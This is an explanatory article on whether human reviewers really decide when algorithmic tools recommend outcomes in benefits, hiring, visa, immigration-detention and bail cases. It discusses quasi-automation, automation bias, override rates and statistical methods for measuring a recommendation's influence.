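# Human intervention in decision-support systems that in practice decide for people

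## When a recommendation becomes the decision

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, ranking, flag or recommendation about a person to someone who formally makes the decision. Banks use these systems to assess loan applications, employers to sort candidates, hospitals to read scans and public authorities to check benefit claims. Some systems use machine learning to derive their rules from past cases, while others apply rules written by officials, such as an income limit. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, classes decision-support systems as partially automated in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025).

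*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe by Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), distinguishes fully automated decisions from partly automated ones. A spam filter that sorts mail with nobody watching makes fully automated decisions. A bank employee who looks at a computer's credit assessment and then decides whether to lend makes a partly automated decision. Many of the risks of discrimination are similar in both cases, the study adds, because people may follow the computer blindly. Calling a system "decision support" is therefore weak evidence that a person makes the decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support although there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO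 Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

An invented benefits office that receives 12,000 claims a month illustrates the terms. For each claim, a tool computes a score and shows a recommendation to approve or refuse it. The threshold is the score at which the recommendation changes from one to the other. The office employs six reviewers, and one of them signs each decision. A reviewer is the person who receives the output and formally decides, or who re-examines the decision later. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people, and the claimant is the affected person. An override occurs when a reviewer approves a claim that the tool recommended refusing, or refuses one that it recommended approving. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers override.

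Each of the six signs 2,000 decisions a month, or 100 a day over 20 working days. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, that leaves an average of four and a half minutes for each claim, with no time for breaks or telephone calls.

### Where the person stands

The reviewers in the benefits office are "in the loop" because no decision takes effect until one of them has approved it. This is one of several places where an organisation can put a person. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, classify these options using examples from a 2020 European Commission White Paper. In the White Paper's example of a person in the loop, which is close to the invented office, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits.

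A person "on the loop" monitors the system while it runs and steps in when something goes wrong. The White Paper's example is a driverless car with a stop button. In the benefits office, the tool would send out approvals and refusals by itself while a supervisor watched the figures and could halt the refusals if their number suddenly doubled.

Review on request comes later still. The output takes effect at once, and a person looks at the case only if someone asks. The White Paper's example is the refusal of a credit card. Lazcoz and de Hert call this arrangement "human out of the loop", but "on request" is clearer, because other writers use the same words as Lazcoz and de Hert for a process with no human in it at all. A claimant would receive a refusal letter that no reviewer had seen, and one of the six would open the file if she complained.

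*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets the system's objectives and reviews its aggregate performance. That person may influence thousands of outcomes without reading any individual claim.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each case the strongest of the four controls. It is also the slowest, and under a high volume of cases it degrades into rubber-stamping. A reviewer who signs 100 claims a day may well change fewer outcomes than a colleague who reads five complaints properly. A person's place in the process determines when she could intervene. Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, took up the question of whether she does.

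### Quasi-automation

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses "quasi-automation" to describe a process in which people serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise automatic system. They take part formally but have little influence on the result. Wagner develops the idea through three cases.

At borders, software combines airline booking records with other data, such as social media data bought from private companies, to estimate how likely each passenger is to belong to a group of criminals. Police officers choose the probability above which they check a passenger. They can in theory ignore any single result, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely in practice. He cites a Frontex (EU border agency) figure that border guards have 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and he doubts that anyone gets much longer to weigh an algorithm's output.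 Police forces also use the searches to calibrate the system, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to them. Wagner concludes that if officers cannot really decline a search, the decision to search is in effect automated, though the officers remain personally liable for it. The evidence for this case is thin, since it rests partly on conversations with people who know the field, and Wagner does not report how often officers declined a search.

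The evidence is firmer for self-driving cars. According to research Wagner cites, drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A driver therefore cannot prevent an accident that unfolds faster than that, even if the law expects her to. Wagner interprets her role as reassuring the public and bearing liability. People also need enough time to intervene in decisions about loans and benefits, although a self-driving car is not a decision-support system in the sense used there.

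Facebook's content moderators had a few seconds for each image or post, low pay and little relevant training. Software chose which complaints reached them, partly by counting how many users had complained, so even with an hour for each item they could have ruled only on the items it passed on. Other software checked their answers for consistency.

Wagner draws seven criteria from these cases for distinguishing real human agency from nominal agency. The table lists them alongside questions that someone could ask the benefits office.

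| Criterion | What points towards quasi-automation | Question for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task | Can a reviewer read a claim in four and a half minutes? |
| Qualification | The person lacks the skills for the task | Would a reviewer recognise a refusal that misapplies the benefit rules? |
| Liability | The person bears heavy liability if the system fails | Who answers for a wrongful refusal, the signatory or the office? |
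| Support | The person gets little help with demanding or distressing work | Where can a reviewer turn with a hard case? |
| Adaptation | The person must adapt to the system | Did the office design the screen around the reviewer's work? |
| Information | The person cannot see everything relevant | Does the reviewer see the claimant's documents, or only the score? |
| Agency | The person lacks authority to change the result, or hardly ever does so | How often does anyone approve a claim against a recommended refusal? |

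Liability is the odd criterion in this list because Wagner treats heavy liability as a warning sign, although one would expect responsibility to go with control. He reasons that the more blame falls on the operator when the system fails, the more likely it is that the organisation keeps her there to take it. That is plausible for a border guard with 12 seconds to decide. But a surgeon also bears heavy liability and has a great deal of control, so liability is a useful warning sign only when the other criteria also indicate a problem.

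Most of the criteria are also matters of degree. Less time makes quasi-automation more likely, but Wagner does not say how little is too little, or how to weigh a well-trained reviewer with no time against an untrained one with plenty. The list is therefore more useful for comparing two ways of organising a review than for judging one on its own. Agency is the criterion that comes closest to a test. Wagner takes part of it from the Article 29 Working Party, the former group of EU data protection authorities, which asked for someone with the authority to change the decision. He adds that the person should regularly do so. Checking this requires the record of past decisions, because a job description can show only that the person has the authority.

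In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) later posed a shorter set of questions about the time, data and options people have and the liability they carry. The question about options is a useful addition because a reviewer whose screen offers only "approve" and "refuse" cannot ask the claimant for a missing payslip, however much time she has.

Quasi-automation is easy to confuse with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without weighing the other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias: overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it, and acting on the system's wrong advice. In the benefits office, a reviewer would show the first form by missing a forged document that the tool had not flagged, and the second by signing a refusal based on last year's income although this year's payslip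 is in the file. Zuiderveen Borgesius mentions that computer advice can seem infallible, and that people may also follow it to minimise their own responsibility. Experiments have found automation bias in several kinds of work, and its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

Automation bias is a tendency in a person, while quasi-automation describes a process and can occur without that bias. For example, a reviewer who sees that a refusal is wrong but has no authority to change it still signs it. The two often occur together, however. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because it came from an automated system, the process becomes in effect equivalent to an automated one. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low,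 moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but its evidence doesn't establish that. It gives no figures for how often officers agreed with the tool, and they may have agreed because they had looked at the cases and found the tool right.

### Binding in practice

A recommendation is binding in practice if the affected person would have received the same answer from an office that issued every recommendation as its decision, without human review. The answer counts as the same even if that office would have sent it a few days sooner.

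This definition starts from the claimant and sets aside the reviewer's state of mind. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that work on human oversight usually focuses on the operator, and argues that whether a caseworker exercises sound judgement is not the only central question. For a claimant whose rent depends on the benefit, it matters little whether the reviewer was biased, rushed or afraid of her manager, because the benefit is refused in each case.

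Because of this simplicity, a single case cannot show whether a reviewer agreed after careful thought or just signed. Suppose one reviewer reads a file for ten minutes and agrees with a recommended refusal, while another signs a similar refusal after five seconds. Both claimants would have been refused anyway, so both recommendations were binding. The difference appears over many cases, especially those where the file contains a good reason to depart from the recommendation. A careful reviewer changes some of those outcomes, so if the reviewers change practically none of them, the recommendation has become the decision.

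An accurate tool can still bind, because binding depends on whether reviewers change the outcome. Suppose the office's tool is correct in 98% of claims, which leaves 240 wrong recommendations a month. If the six reviewers sign everything, all 240 take effect. With a tool that is correct in 80% of claims, 2,400 wrong recommendations would take effect. The harm would be ten times as large, but both tools bind completely. A tool that does not bind is not necessarily good either, since reviewers who overturn correct recommendations on a whim make outcomes worse.

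The same figures show a weakness in Wagner's agency criterion. He considers it highly likely that agency is insufficient where the operator only very rarely disagrees with the machine. But reviewers who caught every error of the 98% tool, and changed nothing else, would override just 2% of recommendations, about two a day for each reviewer, so they would rarely disagree even though their review was excellent. An override rate of 0.1%, or 12 claims a month, would be too low, since at least 228 wrong recommendations a month would stand. How much disagreement to expect depends on how often the tool errs, so a deployer who does not know the error rate cannot interpret the override rate.

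It may be safe to treat an accurate tool's recommendations as binding for many claims, but the tool's accuracy depends on conditions that can change. If parliament raises the income limit in April and nobody updates the tool, its recommendations immediately become worse, and reviewers who are used to approving them will continue to do so. Some benefit decisions also have no single correct answer. Where the rules let an official waive a requirement in cases of hardship, "98% correct" has no clear meaning, and whoever set the tool's threshold has already exercised much of the discretion that the rules gave to the official.

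In many places, the law gives people stronger rights when a decision is taken without a human. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK has had its own version, Articles 22A to 22D, since 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The ICO's draft guidance on the UK rules, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), treats the refusal of a benefit as a legal effect and judges human involvement by whether the person had an actual impact on the outcome. A claimant's rights can therefore depend on what the reviewer did before signing.

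## Finding the step at which the outcome is fixed

A reviewer can change only what is still undecided when the file reaches her. By then someone has chosen the data, the tool has turned them into a score, and the office may have set how long she can spend on the claim. Finding the step that fixes the outcome requires following the case from the data to the consequence and asking at each step what the reviewer can no longer change. The outcome is fixed at the earliest step that nobody later in the process can undo.

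### From data to consequence

A claimant in the invented benefits office lost half her working hours in January, and her latest payslip puts her below the income limit. But the tool takes her income from last year's tax record, because that record arrives electronically, so it recommends a refusal.

The reviewer did not help choose the tax record, and she usually cannot recompute the score with the right income. In credit scoring, the subject of the SCHUFA case before the EU's Court of Justice, a separate company may compute the score. She also cannot change the threshold, which someone set earlier, perhaps to fit the number of cases the staff could handle. If she departs from the recommendation in one claim, the same threshold still applies to the next.

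Filtering or ranking then determines which claims reach a person, and in what order. The display determines what she sees of each claim and which buttons she can press. Once she has signed, another system carries out the decision by sending a letter or stopping a payment. She has a few hours to take back a mistake if letters go out once a day, but no time if they go out as soon as she signs.

Some of these steps constrain the reviewer more than others. A filter that drops a claimant leaves the reviewer nothing to decide. If a screen lets her refuse with one click but requires a written paragraph to approve, she can still approve but is less likely to. The trace should include both kinds of step. The cases should come from the list of everyone who applied, because a sample of the reviewers' files will miss anyone the tool filtered out.

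### People the reviewer never sees

Hiring is a good example of filtering. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. These employers tended to use automated tools to score CVs, written answers, psychometric tests or video interviews before anyone had spoken to a candidate. One company in the chapter *Key findings* receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person 833 hours, or about 22 working weeks.

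Employers generally told the ICO that a person made the decision, because hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO says it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager has been trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the candidates whom the tool marks green, reviews some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated decisions, although the manager made the final click and could have opened every answer.

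The software in this case study lets managers see every applicant. The filter comes from the ranking combined with the number of applications, so an auditor who inspected only the software would miss it. She could also miss it when watching managers if they showed her only how they handle the green candidates. In the same hiring round, a manager can weigh one applicant's answers while another applicant is judged by a score that nobody questioned.

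Employers cannot make up for a lack of human involvement in a decision by pointing to the recruiters who chose the tool's criteria. The ICO does not count design work as involvement, because it happens long before anyone applies and cannot change a particular applicant's result.

Some employers begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and the tool removes anyone who gives the wrong answer. The regulator, the ICO, does not regard the result as a decision, because the tool applies a fixed rule without evaluating anything. That may be a sensible legal boundary, but the step still belongs in the trace, because an applicant who misreads the question is rejected without any manager noticing.

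The ICO's evidence comes from employers who took part voluntarily, and the regulator neither audited them nor studied what happened to candidates. The evidence therefore shows how a system can end up filtering applicants even though a person formally decides, but not how many suitable applicants lost a job as a result. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

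### Scrutiny set in advance

An earlier step can limit how much attention a reviewer gives a case. From 2015 to August 2020, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications. The tool used a series of yes-or-no questions to rate each application green, amber or red, for low, medium or high risk. An officer then decided whether to issue the visa. The tool did not use artificial intelligence, according to *Visas*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Malhotra, 2024).

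The best evidence on how the ratings worked is the immigration inspector's report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017). The Croydon office had a benchmark, which depended on the rating, for how many visit visa applications an officer should decide in a day. The table converts the benchmarks into minutes per application, assuming a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and adds the results for January and February 2017.

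| Rating | Benchmark per day | Minutes per application | Applications | Visas issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 6 | 13,560 | 96.36% |
| Amber | 35 | 13 | 3,662 | 81.08% |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 6,421 | 48.59% |

It makes sense to spend longer on difficult applications. The different success rates do not prove that the ratings caused the refusals, since red applications may have been weaker. A red rating did not fix the outcome, because officers issued visas for nearly half of the red applications. Among applications to settle in the UK, they issued visas for a higher share of red applications (72.22%) than amber ones (62.5%).

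The checks that followed are more worrying, because managers had to review a decision only if it went against the rating, such as a refused green application or an issued red one. If an officer wrongly refused a red application, this routine would not catch the mistake. An officer who issued a visa on a red application had to justify it to a more senior officer, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Croydon had five managers, three short of its agreed number, and more than 3,600 decisions in those two months went against the rating. Each manager therefore had over 720 to review, which left little time to look at anything else.

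Bolt warned of "confirmation bias", meaning that officers might look for evidence that supported the rating and overlook evidence against it. When his inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them, although they described it as only an indicator of risk. But Bolt wrote only of a risk that the tool would become a de facto decision-making tool. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, Foxglove, the legal non-profit that later challenged the tool with the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, cited him as finding that it had become one. The figures for red applications support Bolt's more cautious wording.

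An officer could not undo the use of nationality earlier in the process. The UK Human Rights Blog reports that applicants of certain nationalities automatically received a red rating, and that a refusal counted as an "adverse event" that could help put or keep a nationality on the list of those nationalities. An officer who refused a red application could make the next applicant from the same country more likely to be rated red. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory but withdrew it before a court could rule.

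Its replacement still routed cases. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) describes how applications that met at least three of four conditions, such as a planned stay of under a month, went to a more junior officer and the rest to a senior one. Neal's inspectors found that officers using a later version were, overall, deciding applications on their individual merits, so routing does not have to fix the result. It is useful for the trace to check whether a reviewer who finds a hard case among those routed as easy can get more time for it.

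### Unequal effort

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) applies predefined rules to recommend migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Caseworkers can accept or reject each recommendation. They must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on internal documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests. They also have longer to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse.

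Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC on 18 August 2025. Its summary of the complaint, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, calls these features "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny. In a dispute over access to documents about the tool, the Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

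Both accounts can be true, since a manager may sincerely encourage caseworkers to reject recommendations while the screen makes each rejection slower. Privacy International gives no figures for how often caseworkers accept recommendations, so its evidence shows that rejecting takes more effort than accepting, but not whether this affects outcomes. Requiring a written reason for a rejection is also useful, because a manager can check it and it may reveal a fault in the tool. But if only rejections need a reason, a caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation leaves no reasoning for anyone to check.

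The complaint also covers a tool for reviewing the GPS tags that some migrants must wear. Reviewers are allegedly more restricted here because they can only accept or reject a recommendation, typically to keep the ankle tag or move the person to a device not fitted to the body. Privacy International reports that a separate automated "harm score" sets the minimum time on the ankle tag. If so, a reviewer may influence the type of device, but the score has already determined how soon it can change.

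### When an option disappears

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a risk assessment tool to help its officers decide whom to detain. The tool rated a person's danger to the public and risk of flight, then recommended detention or release, or referred the case to a supervisor. Until 2015 it could also recommend setting a bond. Officers and supervisors could override the tool.

On 5 June 2017 ICE changed the software so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. The Department of Homeland Security said in a statement, quoted in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, that the change aligned the tool with an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release". The headline overstates the change, because the tool could still refer cases to a supervisor. But it made these referrals two-thirds less often than before, and it recommended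 detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimated the effect of the change by comparing decisions made just before and just after it. If the people whom ICE assessed were much the same in both periods, a sudden change in the results must come from the software. He found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, although officers had the same authority as before. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule the releases they ordered.

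Hausman reports that before ICE removed the tool's release recommendation, officers overrode that recommendation well over half the time but virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain. The tool was thus close to binding only when it recommended detention. Removing the release recommendation still halved the number of releases.

The New York figures look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) analysed 20,433 decisions for a lawsuit against ICE. Of the people whom the tool rated low on both risks, officers released about 40% before the change and about 3% afterwards. Hausman attributes the change in final decisions to the change in recommendations. But across all risk levels, the share of people detained without bond had already risen from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015. The tool stopped recommending bond in February 2015, which may explain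 part of that rise, but not why outright releases, which the tool could still recommend, fell from 1,025 to 116 over the same period.

The 2018 figures support the same conclusion. The tool assessed 163 people in New York as low on both risks and referred 144 of them to a supervisor without recommending detention. ICE detained 158 of the 163, so at least 139 of the people referred were detained. People made the decision in those cases, presumably under the same policy that had led to the software change. Hausman's later study is better evidence that the tool itself made a difference, although it cannot separate the effect of the missing option from that of changes to the flight-risk scores.

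Anyone tracing a decision should therefore compare the options on the screen with those the law allows, and check when the on-screen list last changed. An auditor who saw only the 2018 version of the tool would find that officers had full authority to release people, but might never learn that the software once suggested release.

### Selection for investigation

Tax and benefits authorities also use tools to choose whom to investigate. This is a borderline case because selection does not fix the outcome, and the investigator may find nothing wrong. But an investigation can subject even honest people to a home visit, demands for documents or a frozen payment.

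The Dutch data protection authority advised in 2024 that such a selection may begin to affect people only after meaningful human intervention. It therefore matters when the first effect occurs. Suppose the benefits office let a tool pick claims for investigation and froze the payments the same night. An investigator who opened a file three weeks later could clear the claimant, but the claimant might already have missed her rent. If an official with the power to drop the case examined the file before the freeze, the selection would not affect the claimant until a person had considered it.

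If selection only means that an official reads documents already in the file, the claimant may notice nothing, and the case resembles visa routing. But selection is no longer harmless if the flag then counts against her. For example, an investigator who reads "high risk" at the top of the file may treat an ordinary gap in the paperwork as suspicious.

### The map of the benefits office

The table traces the case of the claimant whose hours fell in January, on the assumption that she sent her payslip with the claim and that the reviewer must write a reason for any override.

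| Step | What happens | What the reviewer can no longer change | Can a person still alter this result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of data | The tool reads last year's tax record | The source of the income figure | No, a new source would help only later claimants |
| Score | The tool computes a score from the old income | The score, since the screen has no field for a correction | No |
| Threshold | The score falls on the refusal side of a line that the head of the office set last autumn | The position of the line | No, the head of the office could move it only for later claims |
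| Ranking | Recommended refusals go to the end of the day's queue | The order of the queue | **Yes**, a team leader can move the claim to a quieter day |
| Display | The recommendation fills the screen and the payslip sits behind a tab | The layout | **Yes**, the reviewer can open the payslip |
| Sign-off | Refusing takes one click and approving requires a written reason | The extra work of approving | **Yes**, the reviewer can approve the claim |
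| Execution | Refusal letters go out at six in the evening | Anything, once the letter has gone | **Yes**, until six, and afterwards only if the claimant objects |

The map shows four places where a person could intervene, but they are not independent safeguards. A team leader has no reason to move the claim unless someone has noticed a problem, and nobody will stop the letter if the refusal looks routine. Intervention therefore depends almost entirely on the reviewer opening the payslip at the end of the day, in the four and a half minutes she has.

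A small change in the display would remove even that chance. If the office kept payslips in a system reviewers could not open, and the screen offered no way to ask the claimant about her income, the reviewer could still press "approve" but would have no reason to. The office would then have fixed the outcome when it chose the tax record as its source, before the claimant applied.

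## Measuring how much the reviewer changes

The map of the benefits office shows where a reviewer could change a result. To learn how often she does, the office has to look at its past decisions, and the easiest figure to get from them is the override rate. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, suggests override frequency and error detection rate as indicators for management but sets no target for either. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, goes further and argues that an organisation's data protection impact assessment should review the performance of the people who intervene.

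### What an override rate shows

A low override rate can mean that reviewers considered the files carefully and agreed with the tool, or that they didn't read them, and the log doesn't show which. But the rate does limit how much review can improve accuracy. If reviewers override 1% of recommendations, the final decisions can be at most one percentage point more accurate than the tool's own output, even if every override is right. This limit holds even when the tool's error rate is unknown.

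A single rate also doesn't show which recommendations reviewers overrode. Suppose the tool recommends refusing 3,000 of the month's 12,000 claims and approving 9,000, and the log shows 240 overrides. That is 2%, which looks reasonable for a tool that errs in 2% of claims. But if reviewers made all 240 overrides by refusing claims the tool had recommended approving, the review helped nobody whose claim the tool had recommended refusing. The office should therefore calculate separate rates for recommended refusals and recommended approvals. The ICE officers who often overrode recommendations to release, but virtually never those to detain, would have had an unremarkable overall rate.

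One reviewer could also have made all 240 overrides. Her override rate would then be 12% and her five colleagues' rate would be zero, so a claimant's chance of a real review would depend on who receives the file. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on risk assessment tools in Kentucky and Virginia found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools' recommendations.

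The best-known figures for a low override rate come from Polish job centres. From 2014 to 2019, a tool sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff could accept or change the profile. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they changed just under 1 in 100, though the article doesn't give the number of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, put the share below 4%.

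Neither figure proves that staff agreed with the tool, because an account published by the Berlin research institute HIIG describes rules that made it difficult to change a person's category. The figures also miss some of the changes staff made. Staff entered the answers to 16 of the tool's 24 questions during an interview, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that caseworkers sometimes used those entries to influence the profile. If a caseworker altered the outcome this way and then accepted the recommendation, the log recorded agreement. The ceiling described above doesn't apply to such changes either. An office that lets reviewers edit the tool's inputs should keep every version of them and count the edits that reverse a recommendation.

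National averages also hid local differences. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer made the final decision, while elsewhere staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. An average of 1% or 4% may not describe either kind of job centre.

The pattern is almost reversed in US criminal courts. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. They report that judges often override the tools, which have at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their review separates the tool's accuracy, its accuracy compared with that of an unaided person, and the effect of its advice on a person's decisions. A finding about one does not settle the others. For example, a tool can predict better than judges without improving their decisions if they disregard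 it.

Override rates can also change while the tool stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* compared judges' bail decisions before and after competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they went back to normal shortly afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or were rearrested changed little. If the benefits office measured its override rate only in the month after a newspaper story about fraud, the result might reflect the story more than the office's usual practice.

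### Judging a sample without the recommendation

The office cannot tell from the log what a reviewer would have decided without seeing the recommendation. It can find out by hiding the tool's output for a random sample of claims and comparing the decisions with those for a comparable random sample that goes through the usual process. The difference in decisions between the two groups is the effect of showing the recommendation.

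To hide the output, the benefits office has to remove the score and any colour or summary that comes from the tool. It also has to shuffle the claims, because recommended refusals go to the end of the day's queue and a reviewer could guess the recommendation from a claim's position. Each reviewer should receive claims from both groups, with the same documents and the same amount of time per claim. Otherwise the comparison could reflect how careful or hurried the reviewers were.

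Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should periodically test operators without the system's support. Such a test shows how well operators decide alone, but it measures the system's influence only if the organisation compares the results with decisions the same operators make when they can see the recommendation.

Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 claims without seeing the tool's recommendation and disagree with it in 150. In another 1,000 claims, they see the recommendation and disagree in 10. If the claims were randomly assigned to the two groups, reviewers would have disagreed in about 150 of the second group too had they judged them blind. Showing the recommendation therefore eliminates about 140 of 150 disagreements, or 93%. The difference between the two rates is 14 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of a little over two points, so the recommendation almost certainly influences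 the reviewers.

Whether this influence is harmful depends on who was right. Suppose experts check the 150 disputed claims and find that the tool was wrong in 60. Each claim has only two possible outcomes, so the reviewers were right in those 60 and wrong in the other 90. The experts also find that 6 of the 10 remaining dissents are right.

| Who decides | Errors among the 150 claims | How the number arises |
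|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 90 | The tool was right in 90 of the disputes |
| Tool alone | 60 | The reviewers were right in the other 60 |
| Reviewers who see the recommendation | 58 | They leave 54 of the tool's errors standing and add 4 of their own |

Showing reviewers the recommendation removes 32 errors per 1,000 claims compared with having them work alone. Issuing the tool's output without any review would have removed 30. The reviewers therefore add 2 correct decisions per 1,000 claims, which could be luck, because flipping a coin would get six or more out of ten decisions right 38% of the time.

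People and tool together are more accurate than either alone, but accuracy doesn't show that the reviewers now have almost no influence on the decisions. Of the 140 disagreements with the tool that disappeared once reviewers saw its output, 86 were mistakes and 54 were correct. Those 54 claimants now receive the wrong answer, when a reviewer who had never seen the output would have given them the right one.

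The same loss of dissent can also make decisions worse. If the tool had been wrong in 90 of the 150 disputes, reviewers alone would have made 60 errors. If they saw the recommendation and, as before, dissented rightly in 6 cases and wrongly in 4, they would make 88. Reviewers drop 93% of their dissents in both versions, but the recommendation prevents 32 errors in one and causes 28 in the other, so its influence on reviewers needs to be measured separately from their accuracy.

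The arithmetic assumes that the office assigns claims at random, because a blind group with harder claims would produce more dissents for that reason alone. It also assumes that the office knows the right answer and that there are only two possible outcomes. If the office also decides how much to pay, the tool and the reviewer can both be wrong about the same claim, and the two error counts no longer add up to 150.

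The calculation also assumes that seeing the recommendation never makes reviewers disagree with the tool in the other 850 claims, where they would have reached its answer on their own. A reviewer who distrusts the tool might disagree even there. If 3 of the 10 dissents arose this way, 143 of the original 150 would have disappeared instead of 140. To look for such cases, the office can ask reviewers to record an answer before they see the recommendation, then let them change it. But people may stick to an answer they have just written down, so this method probably understates the tool's influence in ordinary work.

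The 850 claims on which reviewers and tool agree may also contain errors, but under these assumptions those errors are the same in all three rows of the table and do not affect the comparison. The expert therefore needs to check only the 150 disputed claims and the 10 remaining dissents. If she does so before any letters go out, no claimant is harmed by the test. But the office then learns only how the three arrangements compare, not how many claims it gets wrong overall.

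### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

If a tool's recommendation depends on a score threshold, an auditor may be able to measure its influence from old records, without planning a blind sample. Suppose the benefits tool scores claims from 0 to 100 and recommends approval from 60 upwards. Claimants with 59 and 60 points are nearly alike but receive opposite recommendations. If reviewers approve 40% of claims at 59 and 85% at 60, the jump of 45 percentage points is an estimate of how much the recommendation changes their decisions. The jump would be 100 percentage points if reviewers always followed the tool and zero if they ignored it. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Because few claims score exactly 59 or 60, in practice they also use scores further from the threshold and fit a trend on each side.

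The method works only if nothing else changes at the threshold. It also fails if people can move a claimant across the threshold, as a Polish caseworker could by choosing a different answer in the interview. An unusual cluster of claims just above it would suggest that this is happening.

Kentucky's bail courts illustrate both the method and its difficulties. Judges there decide whether an arrested person must put up money to leave jail. The state has used a formula to assess defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where the economist Alex Albright works. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 cases from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, when the formula stayed the same.

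The formula gave each defendant 0 to 24 points for the risk of missing court or being rearrested. Judges could hear over the telephone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the score itself. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

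After the law took effect, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above the line. This gap overstates the effect of the recommendation, because crossing the line also changed the label from "moderate" to "high", and defendants above it were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap of 6.5 percentage points, leaving 6.2 percentage points as the effect of the recommendation.

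There was one more complication, because the law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which they had previously been free to leave out. To estimate how often judges had used it before, Albright turned to the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of the earlier cases. The earlier jump at 14 points therefore left out about a fifth of the label's effect. If *L* is the full effect of the label, the effect of the recommendation, *R*, is

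*R* = 6.2 − 0.20 × *L*

*L* is at most 8.1 percentage points, because 80% of it cannot exceed the earlier jump of 6.5. *R* is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Of defendants with 14 points, 16% avoided money bail, so the recommendation made this outcome roughly 30 to 40% more likely near the line.

The period before the law lasted less than three months, so the earlier jump is imprecise, and the result applies only to defendants close to the line. Albright also examined people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so the recommendation gave judges hardly any new information. Yet the share of these defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions even when it gives the reviewer little new information.

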